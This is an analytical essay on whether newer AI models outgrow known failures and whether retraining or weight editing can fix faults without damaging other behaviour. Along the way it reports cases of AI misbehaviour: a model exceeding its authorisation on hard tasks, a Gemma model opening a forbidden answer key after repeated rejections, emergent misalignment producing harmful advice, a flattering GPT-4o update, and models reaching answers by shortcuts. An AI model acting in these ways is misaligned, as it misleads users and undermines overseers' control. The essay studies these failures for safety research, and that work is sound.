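People also find it harder to recall things in reverse. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and psychologists have found the same with other memorised sequences. In one experiment that Berglund and colleagues cite, changing how the material looked affected backward recall but not forward recall, and some psychologists have concluded that the two rely on different mechanisms. Storing the two directions separately therefore does not by itself show that a learner has missed the rule. But people can still recite the alphabet backwards,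 though slowly, and Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which people who had learned a fact in one order did no better than chance in the other.

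## The view that better models outgrow their failures

Optimists can accept that a model has missed a rule but see little point in teaching it, because the next model will probably arrive soon and may learn the rule anyway. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, lists results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 on 2 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. A team that spent four months writing expert examples to correct GPT-5.6, starting on 9 July, would have finished about a week before GPT-6.2 appeared on the list.

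The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, made this case with failures that Gary Marcus had published. For example, when a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and counted five to seven good answers, depending on how strictly he marked them. The newer version scored four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar question each time to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had. A later post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reports that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 problems that had exposed failures in GPT-3.

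Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting a model only on its old failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. A model that answers every question correctly half the time, at random, will get about half of its old failures right on a retest, even if nothing has changed. Davis and Marcus therefore reran their whole set of about 80 examples and found that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. GPT-3 had correctly worked out in 2020 that six frogs, minus two, plus three, makes seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

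Their test was too small to settle the question, because the 5-point gain is less than its standard error of about 7 points. They also marked strictly, and noted that the newer model's mistakes were subtler and less bizarre.

### A wager on image models

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model of 2022, often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. When the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick tended to end up on the astronaut. A commenter called Vitor thought that fixing this would require an actual model of the world. Alexander bet him $100 that image models would manage it by June 2025. The test had five prompts of this kind, with ten images for each, and Alexander would win if at least one image was right in every detail for three of the five. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the results:

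| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Staff at Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Staff at Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the writer Gwern |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, and withdrew the claim when Surge's professional labellers granted him only the cat in a top hat.

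The bet's terms were generous, since a model that gets one image in ten right has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in ten tries, and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three prompts out of five. But GPT-4o produced its winning images at the first attempt, so it did not need the extra tries. It then failed a longer prompt, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. Alexander compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expects models to overcome the problem by drawing part of the picture at a time and checking it against the prompt.

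### Why a better model might need fewer repairs

Newer models outgrow some failures partly because they train on more text, which covers more situations. If some kind of errand appears on one web page in a billion, a collection of a billion pages has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it. For ten billion pages, the chance is about 0.005%. A larger collection can therefore fill a gap that the developer never knew about, though there will always be rarer errands that it misses.

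Optimists also expect larger models to infer a rule from fewer examples. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, another of Alexander's essays, points out that GPT-2 had about a billion weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and that GPT-3 did much better on Marcus's questions. But GPT-3 also trained on more text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Puzzles that require a new rule each time are a better test. In ARC-AGI-1, which the researcher François Chollet published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by ARC Prize, reports that the latest language models still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning first. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built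 for such puzzles that scored 45% with only 7 million weights. These results suggest that size alone explains little of the progress.

Written reasoning has better support. A model that must answer the car wash question immediately may follow the common advice to walk short distances. If it first writes out what the errand involves, it then computes its answer from text that includes the sentence "the car has to be at the car wash". It can also review a first attempt. Chollet and colleagues quote reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution to a puzzle breaks a requirement and starts looking for another arrangement.

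The earlier formula for long problems, (1 − ε)ⁿ, assumed that the model never corrects a mistake. If it catches and corrects a share c of its mistakes, the chance of finishing all n steps correctly becomes

(1 − ε(1 − c))ⁿ.

If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without one. Using reasoning to catch and correct nine in ten mistakes raises its chance of finishing with none left uncorrected to about 90%. Reasoning is a very general repair because a developer can train this habit on mathematics and code, and the model can then use it on tasks nobody anticipated.

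Reasoning makes a model cost more to run. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the slower Deep Think version used 138,000. A company called Poetiq put Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that repeatedly refines its answers, which raised its score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Reasoning also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Chollet and colleagues think it works reliably only in subjects that the training text covers well and where answers can be checked. The training text covers the subject of the car wash question well, but chatbot users rarely provide a way to check the answer.

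### The record on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games, and a player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level is

(human moves ÷ model's moves)²,

with a cap for models that beat the human figure. A model that needs twice as many moves as people do gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so a model that completed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people, would score about 7%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

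OpenAI's models then improved as follows:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.2% | |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels.

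Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this mixes the two setups. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is still a very large gain over 7.8% in two months. Much of the further rise to 99.9% came from better memory between moves. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, well above its best standard score.

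Better software can also greatly improve an existing model's results. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes such a gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model that kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and credits the result to many design choices rather than any single one. A failure can therefore disappear between two versions of a product largely because of changes to the software rather than the new weights.

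The year's mathematical results are harder to explain by setup alone. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Faisal also reports that OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One wrong step can ruin a proof, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can't sustain a long deduction. But a mathematician can reject a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that works, while someone asking about a car wash usually gets one answer and acts on it.

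### Models that help to repair models

Optimists add that AI will speed up the remaining repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug in Claude Code by reading the program, but diagnosing a fault in the weights requires experiments. A developer who suspects that a particular reward caused a behaviour has to change the reward, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Choosing these experiments well saves a lot of computation.

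*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended tasks from AI development. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them. The paper compared each model with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. At that ratio, a cause that takes an expert 100 hours of computing to find would take the model about 43 hours (95% confidence interval: 23 to 87).

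By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress in the models' final scores has not accelerated, and its doubling time is 14.6 months. It is unclear which measure matters more for repairs. Efficiency matters more to a developer who already knows how to find the cause of a fault, but final scores matter more when nobody can explain the fault.

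TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, whereas a developer with thousands of complaints has to decide what to investigate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Models may therefore be useful for running investigations long before developers can trust them to choose which ones to run.

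### When a published failure becomes training data

A known failure may disappear because the developer trained against it, which from outside can look just like general improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what it was authorised to do 48% of the time when given difficult or impossible tasks without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had designed the test after a real incident, so it knew about the problem and presumably worked on it. The repair succeeded, but it is little evidence of what happens to failures that nobody works on.

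Marcus raises the same objection to the image wager in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agrees that Alexander won, but argues that prompts published in 2022 could have entered the training data, along with many variations written by contractors. GPT-4o failed four times in a row on a new prompt for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a dog with five legs. That prompt was more complicated than those in the wager, and Marcus was looking for failures, so the result could reflect the prompt's difficulty rather than its absence from the training data. GPT-4o also succeeded on a new prompt similar to the old ones, for a scientist at a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Marcus predicts that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

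Other evidence shows more directly that test material gets into training. ARC-AGI puzzles reach a language model as grids of numbers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the test's name nor any colours, yet the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The scored puzzles were not public, so this doesn't mean that Gemini had memorised the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can still prepare for hidden puzzles by having a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a check.

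ARC Prize therefore kept 110 of its 135 games private and made them deliberately unlike the public ones. An early experiment showed that gains on one game may not carry over to another. Researchers who had seen only three of the public games built software to help models play. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but on another the score stayed at zero. Several smaller models show a similar gap between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's latest models do well on both, and their ARC-AGI-3 scores come from private games, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. OpenAI could still have trained them on many invented games in the same format.

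Researchers could separate these possibilities for logic failures by writing 200 questions about errands like the car wash, publishing a random half and keeping the other half secret. A third set, also secret, would cover a different kind of unstated fact, such as whether a shop is open at the time of the visit. If the next model improves only on the published half, it has probably learned those particular questions. If it improves on both halves but not on the third set, its developer has probably trained it on errands. Improvement on all three would be good evidence for the optimists' view. With 100 questions in each half, one answer per question and scores near 50%, the halves would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. All three sets should also include questions that the old model answered correctly, because the next one may get some of them wrong.

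## How much does retraining damage other behaviour?

An updated model can score higher than the old one and still fail questions that the old one answered correctly. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. The update corrects 50 of the 100 wrong answers but makes 30 of the 900 right answers wrong, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The negative flip rate is the share of all questions whose answers go from right to wrong, here 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

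Some researchers divide by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 30 in 900, or 3.3%. This rate is closer to what users notice, because people come to rely on what a system does well. If someone uses a chatbot for 50 tasks that all work, and each is equally likely to break, the chance that this update breaks at least one is 1 − (870/900)⁵⁰, or about 82%.

The new model is wrong on 8% of all questions. If its mistakes were unrelated to the old model's, it would also be wrong on about 8% of the 900 questions the old model got right, or 72. It broke 30, which is 42% of the expected number.

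### Flips that nobody's repair caused

The negative flip rate comes from research on image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of a network, trained on the same pictures and differing only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test pictures one copy was right and the other wrong. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one copy with the other turns 5.2% of the test pictures from right to wrong. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with one of these copies did the same to about 3%.

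If a developer retrains a model from scratch to correct the car wash answer and finds that 5% of other answers have broken, they can't yet conclude that the car wash examples were the cause. Retraining without those examples might have broken just as many.

Keeping the old training data doesn't prevent flips either. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) describes retraining text classifiers, including one that sorts requests to a voice assistant into 60 types, on the old examples plus new ones. Accuracy rose, but the new classifiers still got some texts wrong that the old ones had got right. This happened less often when training started from the old model's weights, as in fine-tuning.

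In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to small language models of the time. They fine-tuned an old and a new version of each model on the same task in the same way, then compared the results question by question. On multiple-choice and mathematics tests, between 2% and 12% of questions went from right to wrong after the update. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on one test of everyday situations only from 72.7% to 72.9%, because 10.3% of the questions went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right.

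*MUSCLE* also mentions negative flips of more than 60%, which may make updates sound more damaging than they are. That figure appears to come from summarising conversations, where the reported rates run from 33% to 55% and the scoring is much stricter. Each summary is scored on the words it shares with a reference summary, and any drop in score counts as a flip. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, 49% of summaries scored lower, although the average score rose slightly. Comparing two equally good writers would give a similar result, because each would be closer to the reference about half the time.

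### Measurements from 2026

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured five updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights, released between late 2023 and early 2025. Their figures are shares of the questions that the old model had answered correctly:

| Update | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) | Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
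|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 24.7% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% | 28.3% |

Overall accuracy rose in 19 of these 20 cases. The 55.2% represents 248 answers out of 5,000 that went from right to wrong, because the old Mistral model had solved only about 9% of the competition problems.

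One of the broken answers is a logic failure. Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen 2.5 gave the correct weekly total, $7,425. Qwen 3 gave $2,925, which is the total for 13 classes, so it seems to have added five and eight without first multiplying the five by the number of weekdays.

The high rates on MMLU-Pro partly reflect guessing. Its questions have up to ten options, and a lucky guess by the old model may become an unlucky one in the new model without any loss of knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the flips to expect from luck as

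chance flips = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b),

where a is the old accuracy, b is the new accuracy and k is the number of options. The first part is the share of questions that the old model got right by luck. If it guesses evenly among ten options, there is one lucky guess for every nine wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 scored 41.5% on MMLU-Pro and Qwen 3 scored 43.6%, so chance accounts for about 0.585/9 × 0.564, or 3.7% of all questions. The update broke 12.2% of all questions, which leaves about 8.5% after the correction.

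To reduce the effect of luck, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked the same two Qwen models each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Qwen 3 did reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. The 12.7% is close to the 12.2% found with single answers, so random variation between attempts can't explain most of the flips. The threshold is lenient, because a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable, but 84% of the changed questions differed by at least four answers in ten.

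Cacioli also shuffled the labels "old" and "new" to see how many losses could arise by chance, and the observed 254 losses fell within that range. But swapping the labels only turns losses into gains and leaves the number of changed questions roughly the same. The test therefore shows that losses did not outnumber gains, but not whether individual losses were real. The changes also followed a pattern, with Qwen 3 gaining in economics, physics and psychology and losing ground in law. A law firm that chose it for its higher total score would have got a worse model for its purposes.

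On MMLU-Pro, the move to Qwen 3 mostly broke answers that the old model was already unsure about. If we pick one answer that the update broke and one that it kept, the old model was less confident about the broken one 81% of the time. The figure falls to 68% on school mathematics. On a small programming test it was 45%, no better than chance, though that test had only 15 broken answers.

Larger commercial models are harder to study because outsiders can't inspect or retrain them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared model versions on judging whether a document is relevant to a search. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini and the short prompt stayed the same, the new model got 28.0% of the previously correct judgements wrong. With a prompt that set out detailed criteria, the figure was 11.5%, so much of the first loss came from a poor match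 between the new model and the short prompt. But detailed criteria didn't always help. After an update to Google's Gemini Flash, the new version got 11.5% of the previously correct judgements wrong with the detailed prompt and 4.8% with the short one.

A model can also appear to lose an ability when only its habits have changed. In March 2023, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of a set of prime numbers as prime, and in June only 2.4%. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, explains that every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would get nearly everything right by answering yes, and nearly everything wrong after its default changed to no. A later version of the study also included numbers that aren't prime, and Cacioli notes that accuracy on that version fell from 84% to 51%. The update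 did change the model's behaviour, but it probably destroyed little mathematical skill.

### When narrow training spreads

All these updates changed many things at once, so they don't show what a repair with a single aim does. In the best-known experiment on narrow training, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice or writing that AI should rule over people. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it did this about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

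Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests in the training data said that the user needed insecure code for a security class. The model apparently generalised from the intention that the code implied. The 20% figure is for questions the researchers selected, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavioral Couplings* that documents can create such links between behaviours. They invented three characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their human friends. Another is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity, and the third likes owls and acacia trees.

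The researchers first trained a model on 1,000 documents about a character, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories, mixed with ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two traits, and asked it ten questions about the other trait, ten times each.

After training on the documents alone, the first trait appeared in at most a negligible share of answers and the second in none. Fine-tuning alone produced only the trait it targeted. After both stages, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and which of two models the researchers used. For example, a model that had only been taught to explain science like a rubber duck urged users to let their friendships fade.

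The link was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the models on a similar trait that the documents hadn't mentioned, such as an interest in chemistry, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with at least 49% after fine-tuning on the matching trait. Links could also form chains. Some documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Fine-tuning on the duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned the duck style and whisky together.

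In terms of the gradient rule, the documents seem to have aligned two behaviours that were previously largely unrelated. The model behaves normally after the first stage, so a developer who tests it then can't tell what a later repair will bring out. Searching the training data for documents that contain both behaviours may not help, because a chain can link them without any single document containing both.

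However, the documents linked the traits unusually directly. The instructions for writing them presented the link between each pair of traits as an established fact, and some even included the claim that anyone without the first trait would lack the second. Web text seldom links two behaviours this strongly, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the same effect occurs in ordinary pretraining.

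### A repair that damaged error correction

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report a repair to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and a side effect they had set out to measure. When a user kept rejecting the model's answers, its replies sounded more distressed and it broke more rules. It misbehaved in 65% of test situations after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral messages. Most of the increase came from the model opening an answer key it had been told not to read.

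The researchers tried several kinds of further training to reduce this. To compare them fairly, they gave every version of the model the same conversations with seven rejections. They also tested whether each version could still correct a mistake they had planted in a worked arithmetic solution.

| Further training | Change in misbehaviour | Change in planted mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Calmly worded solutions, plus examples of finding and fixing mistakes | −18.5 points | +3.3 to +5.5 points |
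| Calmly worded solutions only | −11.7 points | −2.0 to −3.2 points |
| Training towards a joyful character | −29.2 points | −5.2 points |
| Documents that present failure in a better light | −39.1 points | −22.7 points |

The two treatments that reduced misbehaviour most also did the most damage to other behaviour. The joyful model, which was trained to take failure lightly, noticed 24.5% of planted errors in another test, down from 40.5%. The model trained on the last treatment's documents corrected fewer real mistakes than the original, but it flagged 21% of correct solutions as needing a fix, compared with 10% for the original, which doesn't fit the explanation that it had stopped looking for mistakes.

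The first two rows are the most useful for planning a repair. They differ by 1,500 examples of finding and fixing mistakes, and adding those examples turned the damage into a small improvement. People who blame missing data would predict this result, and adding the examples resembles replay. But the researchers could add the right examples only because they already suspected that error correction was at risk. The result also comes from a single model. The joyful character and the documents had one training run each, so variation between runs could explain part of the 5.2-point loss, although a 22.7-point loss is much harder to explain that way.

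### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o shows that a commercial developer can miss this kind of damage despite extensive testing. The company published a short account of the problem on 29 April 2025 and a longer one on 2 May.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

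Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w is above one third. A change that raises w from zero to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this, because either one alone raises w only to 0.2.

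Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time but had not added a test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first account, OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. After returning to the old weights, it said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

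A larger set of ordinary test questions would probably not have helped, since a model can flatter users and still answer such questions correctly. The user trial was misleading because it measured approval, and the fault was that the model had become too good at winning it.

### Updates that improved nearly everything

These cases show that serious damage is possible, but not that it is common, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to updates that go wrong. Studies that follow whole families of models find less damage.

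*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) checked 2,577 solutions to difficult science questions for correct answers that models had reached by a shortcut. OpenAI's models became more accurate and took fewer shortcuts with each version tested (GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), and so did three versions of Gemini Pro. Claude Opus improved in the same way up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 was less accurate than 4.7 and took more shortcuts.

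The pattern is similar for softer skills, with most updates improving them and an occasional one making them worse in some respect. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested how models respond to people who want emotional support, and most model families improved steadily from one generation to the next. The exception was GPT-5, which was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice. Its score on that quality fell by 2.44 points, while no other quality changed by more than 0.77. The comparison used 26 scenarios, and the drop did not show in the overall score.

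The broadest evidence on training itself comes from Harmon and colleagues, who compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases, using 12 public tests and correcting for guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Training a base model on reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and logic, though knowledge about culture suffered more than other subjects. Larger models usually forgot less.

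Their most relevant result for repairs is that a finished assistant forgot very little when developers trained it briefly on a small set of worked reasoning examples. It also gained little outside the training subject. Large amounts of narrow training were riskier, and models trained heavily on code consistently forgot a lot. Some of that forgetting was a failure to follow instructions, such as giving numbers when the test asked for letters or burying the answer in code. A user would still experience this as damage, but it may be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

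A small dataset doesn't guarantee a small side effect, though. Hahm and colleagues needed only 1,000 questions and answers to bring out a trait nobody had trained for. The tests Harmon and colleagues used would not have measured whether a model discourages friendships.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) both report that reinforcement learning disturbs old skills less than fine-tuning on examples does. Both attribute this to the model learning from answers it produced itself.

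A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question 60% of the time, a right answer in its own words 39% of the time, and a right answer in the wording of a textbook 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer can simply scale up the two right ones until they add up to 100%. Fine-tuning on the textbook has to raise the 1% answer to 100%. A standard measure of how far the probabilities have moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

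D = Σ new × ln(new / old).

For reinforcement learning, each right answer becomes 2.5 times as likely (1/0.4), so D = ln 2.5, or about 0.9. For fine-tuning, D = ln 100, or about 4.6. Both models now always answer correctly, but the fine-tuned one has moved much further from where it started. *RL's Razor* reports that this distance, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. Sheng and Lu note that *Retaining by Doing* found it to be a limited and inconsistent predictor.

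Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two methods, and forgetting in reasoning training was similar enough that they reported the results together. But they compared finished models from different developers, who had used different data and amounts of training. In the experiments that favoured reinforcement learning, models were trained on the same task by both methods, so those experiments are better evidence for comparing the methods. The survey by Harmon and colleagues is a better guide to what happens in practice, where the choice of data may matter more.

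A model that learns from its own answers can still pick up bad behaviour from a bad reward. OpenAI trained the flattering GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, and the model kept its ability to answer questions, but its manner changed. Reinforcement learning might work well for fixing the car wash answer, since most models already say "drive" some of the time. A developer would have to make sure that the reward doesn't also favour driving to the bakery.

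### What would settle the question

Nobody has measured how often an ordinary fix damages other behaviour. Most of the figures above compare generations of models, which differ by far more than one fix, and the experiments on narrow training used tasks that researchers chose because they expected them to cause damage.

A convincing study would start with a list of repairs that a developer made, including the uneventful ones. For each repair, the developer would train the model twice from the same starting point, once with the repair examples and once with the same number of ordinary examples. Both versions would answer the same questions, several times each. The difference between their negative flip rates would measure the damage from the repair. The second version is essential because Yan and colleagues found a flip rate of about 5% between two copies of a network that nobody had tried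 to change.

The questions should come from real conversations across many subjects, with some open-ended ones on matters such as flattery, advice and obedience to rules. About 10,000 would be enough to detect moderate damage. If the ordinary version fails on 3.0% of them and the repaired version fails on 3.5%, the difference is about twice its standard error. A loss confined to a small subject such as tax law might still not show up in the total, so the developer would need to check each subject separately.

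The number of repairs matters as much as the number of questions. If 5 of 50 repairs were harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. If 20 of 200 were harmful, the range would narrow to about 6% to 15%. Only a large developer has made that many repairs and kept the model versions from before and after each one. Outside researchers could run a smaller study on open models, but they would have to invent most of the repairs themselves.

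## Can a repair be confined to its target?

Model editing is meant to avoid the side effects of further training by finding the weights that store one fact and changing only those.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which many later methods build on. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal numbers. Then they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original numbers for one token at one layer, to see which ones brought "Seattle" back.

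Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the numbers at a single middle layer, for the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately. Attention, which moves information between tokens, mattered much less there. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, and chose layers 3 to 10 for its edits.

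### Calculating the change

ROME treats one part of a feed-forward layer, a grid of weights W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, called the key, represents the Space Needle. Multiplying W by k gives another list, called the value, which encodes what the model recalls about the tower.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key by averaging over 50 short texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", because it should still be a tower. The last step changes the weights:

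new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text sampled from Wikipedia, and it shifts the change towards directions that are rare among those keys.

In the three-weight model from earlier, correcting the car wash question on its own raised the bakery output from 0 to ½. Suppose C includes each of the three inputs once by itself, and the bakery question once. The formula then still raises the car wash output to 1, but the bakery output rises only to ⅕. If C includes the bakery question ten times, the bakery output rises only to 1/32. This method needs only typical inputs, whereas replay also needs answers to them. But it best protects what is common in the sample, so rare knowledge is again the most at risk.

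*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers and solves for the weights that give the smallest total error on the old and new facts together.

### Does the edit work, carry over and leave the rest alone?

Suppose an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The model should now say "baseball" when asked for his sport. It should also say so when the question is worded differently, and it should still know that Magic Johnson played basketball. Meng and colleagues ran these three tests on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, after editing 10,000 facts:

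| Method | Edited facts right | Rewordings right | Unrelated facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, all at once | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

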